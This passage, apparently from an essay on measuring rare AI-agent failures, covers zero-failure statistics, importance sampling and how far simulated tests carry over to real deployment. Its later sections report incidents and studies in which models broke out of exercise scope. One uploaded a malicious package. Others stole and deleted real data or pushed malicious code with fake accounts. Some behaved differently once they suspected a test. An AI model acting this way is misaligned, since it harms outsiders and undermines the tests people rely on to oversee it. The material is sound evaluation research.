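|---|---|
| One action | 0.015% |
| One run | 0.30% |
| One hour (six runs) | 1.8% |
| One employee's year (1,250 runs) | 98% |

The data are compatible both with 99.985% of actions being safe, as a supplier could truthfully say, and with nearly every employee seeing a failure within a year. A company with 800 such employees gives the assistant a million tasks a year.

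Converting between units assumes that the risk stays constant. If real tasks take 200 actions instead of 20, a constant risk per action gives a bound of about 3.0% per task. But an assistant may make more mistakes late in a long task, when the conversation is long and earlier errors have piled up. Runs that stop after 20 actions provide no evidence about the other 180.

### Aircraft software and the limits of testing

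Engineers had to measure very small failure rates long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control system that must have a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, which is more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

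The requirement looks even stricter when stated per input. If the system receives ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 on each ten-hour flight, and its failure probability per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli add that if this probability changes during a flight, engineers must test each stage of the flight separately, which takes even longer.

Testing faster than real time helps most with systems that receive few inputs. With tests that take a tenth of a second each, the expected time to the first failure falls to 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour and to about 16 months for one that receives one input a day. An office assistant also gets only a few tasks an hour, but each simulated run takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

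Butler and Finelli also examine whether engineers can extrapolate a program's reliability from its improvement over repeated repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight-control requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

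Littlewood and Strigini likewise write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that requirements for the most critical software often lie at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that they wrote the paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion "per hour, or per cycle". For a system with ten cycles a second, the per-hour and per-cycle requirements differ by a factor of 36,000.

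### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel for comparison, with the time this would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour:

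| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate a rate like human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

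The first row uses the calculation for a zero-failure result, with miles in place of runs. It gives the smallest distances because it assumes a perfect record. A fleet that was only 5% safer than human drivers would need to drive 215 billion miles to have the same chance of showing the difference.

The columns matter as much as the rows because road tests can provide good evidence about crashes long before they provide any about deaths. Similarly, the office team could learn a lot about misfiled invoices from 1,000 runs but little about the rare mistake that ruins the company.

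Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. They recommend other methods alongside it, including simulation, and expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND (Kalra and Paddock's institute) and two companies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for RAND's estimate that a fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting a 20% improvement. A fleet with that improvement would have about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal approximation to work fairly well.

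### Adding evidence from outside the test

Conservative Bayesian inference is a stronger reply because it lets an assessor count evidence from outside the road test. Suppose that, before any driving, design reviews and component tests make the assessor 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of human drivers'. Even with the least favourable prior that fits this belief, 69 million miles without a death would make it 95% probable that the car is safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts only 50% sure would need 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure.

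The saving therefore depends on how well the earlier evidence supports the 90%. If the reviews and component tests all overlooked the same hazard, the assessor will stop the road test too early.

The method is little help to the office team over a million tasks. If the team assumes only a 50% chance that the assistant is perfect, the guaranteed chance of clean runs falls from 83% for the next 1,000 to about 50% for the next million, so the test has added almost nothing to the starting belief. In the worst case, the assistant fails about once in 130,000 tasks, so it would almost certainly pass the test and then fail seven or eight times in a million tasks.

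### When an agent keeps its progress

When a harm takes several steps, the risk over many attempts depends on what happens after a failed step. Developers often test for a dangerous ability by dividing a long task into milestones and starting the agent from a prepared state before each one. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. On one task with four milestones, each model tried every milestone ten times without help and never succeeded.

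Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask how many attempts this record can support if the agent must have at most a 1% chance of completing the task. They use a confidence level of 97.5%. If all four milestones are equally hard, the highest success rate compatible with 40 failures is:

1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 8.8%

Suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row, with a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. In B attempts, such a sequence can end on any of B − 3 attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation, which also covers milestones of unequal difficulty, raises the limit to 185.

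If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes complete the task, whether or not they are consecutive. With an 8.8% success rate, its chance of completing the task is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record supports only ten attempts. In 169 attempts, the chance is more than 99.9%.

An attempt here is one try at one milestone. If a user instead counts complete trials, each running from the start to the first failure, the limit under full reset is 166 trials. A safety policy that limited "attempts" without defining the term could be hard to apply.

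The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use, whatever has happened so far, is never higher than its chance from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption*, and the milestone tests don't check it. An agent that learns from its failures would violate the assumption.

A shared cause of success would have the same effect. Suppose the agent finds a trick in 8.8% of its campaigns and passes every milestone whenever it does. Separate tests of each milestone would still show a success rate of 8.8%, but the agent would complete all four in 8.8% of campaigns instead of 0.006%. The model also rules out shortcuts that skip a milestone.

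The office assistant might need several steps to leak a confidential file, such as finding it, gaining access and sending it. The simulator erases all progress after each run. If the real assistant keeps notes between tasks, or keeps any access it has gained, each failed attempt could leave it closer to a leak.

### Importance sampling

A team can learn about rare failures from fewer runs if it makes them more common in a known way and then corrects for the change. This method is called *importance sampling*. The team runs an altered version of the system that fails more often, and gives each run a weight equal to its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the altered one:

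estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × t(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of runs, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if run i contains a failure and 0 otherwise. The original system would produce that run with probability t(xᵢ), and the altered one with probability q(xᵢ).

Suppose the office assistant deletes a protected record in 0.01% of runs, and an altered version does so in 10%. In the simplest case, every run with a deletion is 1,000 times less likely under the original, so its weight is 0.001. If 500 runs of the altered version contain 50 deletions, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. If we ran the original 500 times instead, we would see no deletions 95% of the time.

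Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to open language models. They first showed that a single answer per request is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

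They then created altered models by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal calculations to make refusals less likely. To keep the weights from varying too much, they mixed the altered model's probabilities with the original's, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

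The formula is valid only if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. Even then, it can mislead if the altered model seldom produces some of them. Suppose the office assistant also leaks files in 0.02% of runs, while the altered version does so in only 0.01%. In 500 runs of the altered version, the team has a 95% chance of seeing no leaks, and it would then report a total failure rate of about 0.01% instead of 0.03%. Otherwise, it would see at least one leak, and each leak, with a weight of 2, would add 0.4 percentage points to the estimate. The method is right on average, but most teams would get an estimate that was too low in this case.

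Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and they left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison is therefore little evidence that their smallest estimates, such as a probability of 5 in a trillion, are accurate. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and errors by the model that judges harmfulness affect the estimates.

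Long agent runs would be harder, because the weights multiply with each message. If each of 20 messages could double or halve the weight, the final weight could be anywhere from about a millionth to about a million. A few runs could then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations but tested only single answers.

A precise estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the risk from similar requests. Phi-4, another of the models, had about a one-in-a-million probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question in 25 ways without trying to trick Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer to one version was 19%.

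### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Because risk varies so much between requests, the most dangerous request in a deployment may be much worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much worse. They measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

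They found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities often follows a power law in the number of requests. For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third as the number of requests grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The team can therefore forecast a serious risk even if it has never seen the behaviour.

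Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. About a third of all the forecasts understated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error.

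For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because this takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases.

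Angell and colleagues later tested forecasts with their own estimates. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, used 30% of the resulting 7,725 to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, and found close agreement. This is a fairly easy test because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the random split put rewordings of nearly every original request in both groups.

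Forecasting assumes that users will keep sending the same kinds of request and that the trend will continue. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kinds of request change, and they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from the office team's 1,000 runs to a million tasks would span all three. The team would also need a failure probability for each scenario, which it can't get from a count of zero failures, because a scenario with 50 clean runs might have a failure probability of 5% or of one in a billion.

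### Proving part of the input space safe

A team can also reduce the number of runs by proving that some inputs can't cause a failure. Ray and Thakkar divide a program's possible inputs into regions. They use software that analyzes the code to try to prove each region safe or unsafe, and they use random testing for the regions where neither can be proved.

Suppose the program must fail on at most one input in a billion. Testing alone needs about 3 billion clean runs. If a proof covers all but a share w of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and r is the highest acceptable failure rate, the number of clean runs falls to:

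n = 3 × w / r

If 0.1% of inputs are left unproved, the team needs 3 million test runs, all drawn from those inputs. It needs no test runs if less than a billionth of inputs are unproved.

Ray and Thakkar tried the combination on 126 small programs from a software verification contest and got the exact success rate for 59 of them, compared with 51 for proof alone and none for sampling alone. For common failures, ordinary sampling was sometimes faster, because proofs take time too.

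Current tools can't analyse a large language model in this way, but a team can prove properties of the simpler software around it. Suppose the office team proves that in 99% of tasks the assistant has no permission to delete protected records. It then runs the assistant 1,000 times on tasks drawn only from the other 1% and sees no deletions. The upper bound on the deletion rate over all tasks is 0.299% × 0.01, or about 0.003%, which allows for about 30 deletions in a million tasks instead of 3,000.

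This bound depends on the 99% figure, and Ray and Thakkar assume that the distribution of inputs is known exactly. If the assistant has deletion rights in 10% of the company's real tasks, the bound is ten times higher and allows about 300 deletions. The proof also depends on how well it describes the software. For example, a proof about the delete command doesn't cover an assistant that empties a file by overwriting it.

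## Why a clean simulation may not carry over to the real world

The office team's 0.3% bound applies to a simulated company. A real company differs from it in ways the team may not know about, so even a perfect record in the simulator is limited evidence about real companies.

### The transfer inequality

The failure rate in real use can exceed the simulated rate only by a limited amount:

deployment failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

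Here d is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of outcomes in simulated and real runs. It is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. An unsafe action is one such event, so its probability can't differ between the simulator and the company by more than d.

The distance d is easy to calculate when there are only a few possible outcomes. Suppose the simulated manager responds to a request by saying yes, saying no or staying silent, each a third of the time, while the real manager says yes 5% of the time, says no 5% of the time and stays silent 90% of the time. The probability of silence differs by about 57 percentage points between the simulator and the company. No event has a larger gap, so d is about 57%.

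If the office team knew that d was 5%, it could guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.3% + 5%, or 5.3%. A million clean runs instead of 1,000 would lower the first term to 0.0003% and the total to 5.0003%. The team can reduce the second term only by making the simulator more like the company or by learning more about how the two differ.

The 5.3% is a worst case that assumes all the probability the simulator misplaced belongs to runs with an unsafe action. If the real company differs from the simulated one only in the layout of its invoices, d could be large while the failure rate hardly changes. But the team needs a reason other than clean simulated runs to believe that the differences are this harmless.

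In practice, the team has no easy way to find d. Complete office runs vary so much that hardly any two are alike, so comparing their frequencies would take an enormous number of real runs. If the team looks only at whether each run contained a failure, d is the difference between the two failure rates, which is what the team wanted to know in the first place. The inequality is therefore mainly useful as a reminder that d is unknown.

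### Where the distance comes from

If the team changes the simulator into the real company one step at a time, the total distance is at most the sum of the distances for each step. A distance of 5% might consist of 2% for the mix of tasks and 1% each for timing, people and the assistant's reaction to being tested.

A wrong mix of situations is the easiest of these to correct. Suppose the assistant fails at the same rate in any given situation in the simulator and in the company, and no situation is more than ten times as common in the company as in the simulator. Then the company's failure rate is at most ten times the simulated one, which gives a bound of 3%. This argument fails for situations that the simulator leaves out, because their simulated frequency is zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. Developers can include more of these situations by starting simulations from real conversations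 with personal details removed.

Timing is hard to simulate accurately. A simulated file might vanish as soon as the assistant deletes it, while a real storage service might take a minute to update. An assistant that checks immediately still sees the file and may decide it needs a more drastic command.

Simulated people tend to read a request before they approve it and to answer the question they were asked. A real manager may approve ten requests without reading any of them, and the simulator will never produce the resulting failures.

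The assistant can also behave differently in a simulation than in the real world. If it acts more carefully when it suspects a test, that difference will remain even if the simulation models the company's files and staff perfectly, as long as something still reveals the test.

### Forty-two lights that were still on

Smart homes are simple enough that researchers can measure some of this directly. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran matched trials in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home with smart lights. A camera provided an independent record of whether the lights were on. Before each session, the researchers tested whether the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one, and they discarded sessions in which dusk or bright sunlight made that impossible.

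In the main set of 240 trials, a fixed plan sent commands to the lights, and the simulator passed every trial. The real home gave four different answers, depending on what counted as success:

| What the researchers checked | Failures in the simulator | Failures in the real home |
|---|---|---|
| State when the command reported completion | 0 of 240 | 240 of 240 |
| State reported by the software at a set moment | 0 of 240 | 20 of 240 |
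| Light seen by the camera at a set moment | 0 of 240 | 42 of 240 |
| Light seen by the camera once it had settled | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The 42 failures lasted less than a second. They occurred when a check ran within about a quarter of a second of the system telling a light to switch off. A moment later the light was off, and the simulator's state matched the home's.

Zhan and colleagues call the chance of such an error the *False Clearance Risk*:

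FCR = P(real system fails | simulator passes)

The real failure rate for the camera's momentary check was 17.5% (42/240), while the simulator recorded no failures, which suggests that d was at least about 17.5%. For the settled light, the data are compatible with a risk of zero, and the 95% upper bound would be 1.2% if the trials were independent. On the same runs, the simulator was therefore a good guide to the settled light but a bad guide to the momentary check.

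The researchers chose lamps because a lamp that stays lit for a fraction of a second does no harm, and they could not safely rehearse the same mistake with a burner. Their motivating example is a house that turns off its devices, including a space heater on a smart plug, when the car leaves. If the software wrongly reports that the heater is off and nothing else is monitoring the room, nobody will notice. Reported states can also stay wrong for much longer than a second. After someone switched on a television by other means, the system kept reporting it as off for at least about 160 seconds.

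Adding a second simulator did not help. Zhan and colleagues worked out what result S5-HES, another smart-home simulator, would have given for 160 of the physical trials. S5-HES runs in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not assess the 40 trials with the shortest delay. On the other 120, its results matched SimuHome's every time, including on 21 trials in which the camera had recorded a failure. Requiring a trial to pass in both simulators lowered the False Clearance Risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because S5-HES gave no result for a quarter of the trials. Agreement between two simulators is weak evidence if their designers left out the same things.

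The errors turned out to be predictable. The researchers used some trials to estimate how often each kind of check failed. Without changing those estimates, they then predicted the failures on a new arrangement in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all 11 sessions, their predictions beat a simpler method that ignored the kind of check. However, curtains kept the lighting constant in the last eight sessions, and in seven of those a lookup table of each device's past delays did better still. The verdicts in this part came from the home's own software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

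The study is narrow. Its predictions cover one arrangement in one home, with 132 trials, and six of the last eight sessions produced identical results, so the sessions carry less information than their number suggests. At two other sites, an office and a second home, Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in the reported or settled states. The devices there updated their reported state only after confirming the change. The cameras at those sites could not time events within a second, so the researchers recorded no verdict on brief failures. These results do not give a general rate at which simulators wrongly clear an agent. To estimate that rate for the office assistant, a team would have to run matched tasks in its simulator and in the company's real systems.

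### Simulations that were connected to the internet

The smart-home simulator left out part of the real setting, whereas the test environment in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 included a connection to the real internet.

All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. A Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

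Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One machine leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system but stopped after identifying it as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed and the model eventually attacked someone else's machine.

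Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this at face value. Later experiments made that explanation of its behavior less convincing. When researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Stronger signs that the systems were real changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did. It gave up its original plan only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet,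 and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

### Why four incidents don't give a rate

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. The company came across them in August, while preparing material for the independent evaluator METR, and found the fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious.

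An incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, although the models behaved no better. Anthropic had added transcripts from other kinds of work, including training runs and logs of subordinate agents. Most of the added transcripts offered little chance of a similar incident.

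Neither figure is a deployment rate. The denominator would have to be the number of runs in which a model had real access, a task it couldn't solve within the rules, and some reason to look elsewhere, and nobody has counted those runs. The numerator is also uncertain, because incidents can go unnoticed, as the first search showed, and because the four incidents included seven runs, four of which were attacks on the same company by the same model in the same exercise.

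Real use is safer than these tests in some ways and riskier in others. Ordinary customers don't tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic's released products have safeguards that the tests lacked. But real tasks routinely come with an internet connection, which the tests had only by mistake.

### Rates from simulated replications

To measure the behavior, Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, using another AI model to simulate the environment. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

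Anthropic advises caution about these percentages. The model that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates above those of a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the tested model had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake, which was true in these simulations.

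The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

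| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5 has the worst results in both sets of simulations, but the figure for Mythos 5.1 is 33% in one set and 0.3% in the other. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two teams counted different things. Anthropic included fake identities and other steps short of delivery. Still, readers who saw only one figure would judge the model very differently depending on which one it was.

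The two models with a rate of zero also gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as not being able to get an account. GPT-5.5's rate might not stay at zero in a real setting with fewer obstacles.

### What a model's suspicion does to a test

A simulation may overstate how badly a model would behave in real use if the model treats its surroundings as simulated and harmful actions as unimportant. It may instead understate the problem if the model treats the situation as a test of its values and behaves better than usual.

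Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of alignment far more often than Mythos 5 did, so the researchers can't say with confidence whether the newer models' lower rates reflect better values or better detection of tests.

It is becoming common for models to suspect that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that pre-release tests of new models suggest several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.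 The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

If the office assistant voiced suspicion of a test in 90% of its 1,000 runs, the 100 clean runs without such a remark would on their own give an upper bound of 2.95%. Even that bound assumes that an assistant that doesn't mention a test doesn't suspect one, which is doubtful. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the UK runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the level of suspicion during the runs is unknown.

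A model can write that it is probably in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, so a stated suspicion doesn't show that the suspicion changed its behavior. Statements about harm are no more reliable as a guide to action. In the UK replication of the original incident, researchers edited Mythos 5's notes to make it increasingly clear that the target was a real person. The model increasingly agreed, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm, but when left to continue its task it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 such edits. After researchers added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

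To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to vary that suspicion. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), as summarised by FAR.AI, reported that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a programming task that tempts models to cheat. When one line was added saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days, but a fall as large as Fable 5.2's would make a clean result from that model hard to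 trust.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did *worse* in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its results a great deal, and a wrong explanation moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

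This may explain part of the disagreement. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also said what the benchmark measured. A model can recognise a test without being told what the testers want. If it infers that they want the task finished by any means, it may behave worse than it would for a customer. So a team can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes an agent look safer, or correct for it with a fixed allowance. It can run the same scenarios with different cues about their purpose. Any spread in the failure rates roughly indicates how much evaluation awareness adds to d.

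### How a simulator earns trust

Engineers usually judge whether a simulator is adequate for a stated purpose. SimuHome was adequate for deciding whether a light would end up off, but not whether it would be off a tenth of a second after the command. The office team should also state what it wants its simulator to show, for example that the assistant won't delete protected records when a manager is slow to answer.

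The next step is to compare the simulator with real measurements, such as how long managers take to reply, how often they approve a request they should have refused, and how long the storage service takes to show a deletion. These comparisons need to cover the conditions in which the team will use the simulator. In 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests behind the program, so those tests were little evidence of whether its answer was right.

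NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The 2024 edition, NASA-STD-7009B, covers how to document a simulation's intended use, its limits and the uncertainty in its results. The credibility scale from the first edition in 2008 scores several factors separately, including the quality of the input data, the simulation's record in earlier use and its validation. A simulation gets the top validation score only if its results agree with real-world data. Agreement with another simulation scores much lower, which is consistent with what happened with the two smart-home simulators.

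UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, takes a similar approach to vehicle systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers may use simulation to support their case, but they must show that it is credible. The regulation lists five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the particular assessment.

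NASA and the UN had spacecraft and cars in mind. Unlike a rocket, a language model may respond to cues that it is in a simulation, so a team testing one also needs the experiments that vary those cues.

A comparison with real measurements is more convincing if the developers couldn't adjust the simulator to fit those measurements. Zhan and colleagues therefore locked their predictions before the final physical tests. The office team could use its simulator to predict how the assistant will handle 100 real tasks in a copy of the company's systems, and then run the tasks. If the simulator predicts a deletion rate of zero and the assistant deletes three records, the team has learned more about d than it would have from another 100,000 simulated runs.

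After that, the company can introduce the assistant in stages. At first, the assistant might only propose actions on real requests while staff do the work. This tests it on the right mix of tasks at little risk, though nobody sees its messages or reacts to them. Next, it might act with a person's approval, and later act alone on records that the company can restore. Even a small number of real tasks is informative at this point. If the 5% distance were correct, the office team's 1,000 simulated runs would put an upper bound of 5.3% on the failure rate. A random sample of 55 real tasks without a failure gives the same bound, with no distance to add. This assumes that the assistant works under the same conditions as it will later and that reviewers would notice any failure.

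### What simulation is good for

Running fifty-five real tasks can cause real damage, however, and for some dangers even one real test is too risky. A company can't stage a real ransomware attack to see how its assistant responds, and such an attack might not happen in years of careful deployment. A simulator can produce one every day. The team then has to judge how closely the simulated attack resembles a real one, but it has at least seen the assistant respond to something similar.

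Simulated failures also carry over better than simulated successes. The transfer inequality works in both directions, so the deployment failure rate is at least the simulated rate minus d. If a model attacks outsiders in 60% of simulated exercises, d would have to be at least 60% for it never to do so in real exercises of that kind. When the simulated rate is as low as one failure in 1,000 runs, the inequality isn't useful, because a d of just 0.1% reduces the lower bound to zero.

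The team can still learn from that single failure. If the assistant deleted a protected record because the simulator showed it the wrong file name, the simulator is at fault. If the same events could happen in the company and didn't depend on a flaw in the simulation, that one failure refutes the claim that the assistant never deletes protected records.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such a failure as important evidence even if the model wrote at the time that everything around it was fake, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real person.

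Simulation also lets researchers test what would have prevented a failure. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points just before harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Repeating the attack on live systems to test this would have been irresponsible. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.
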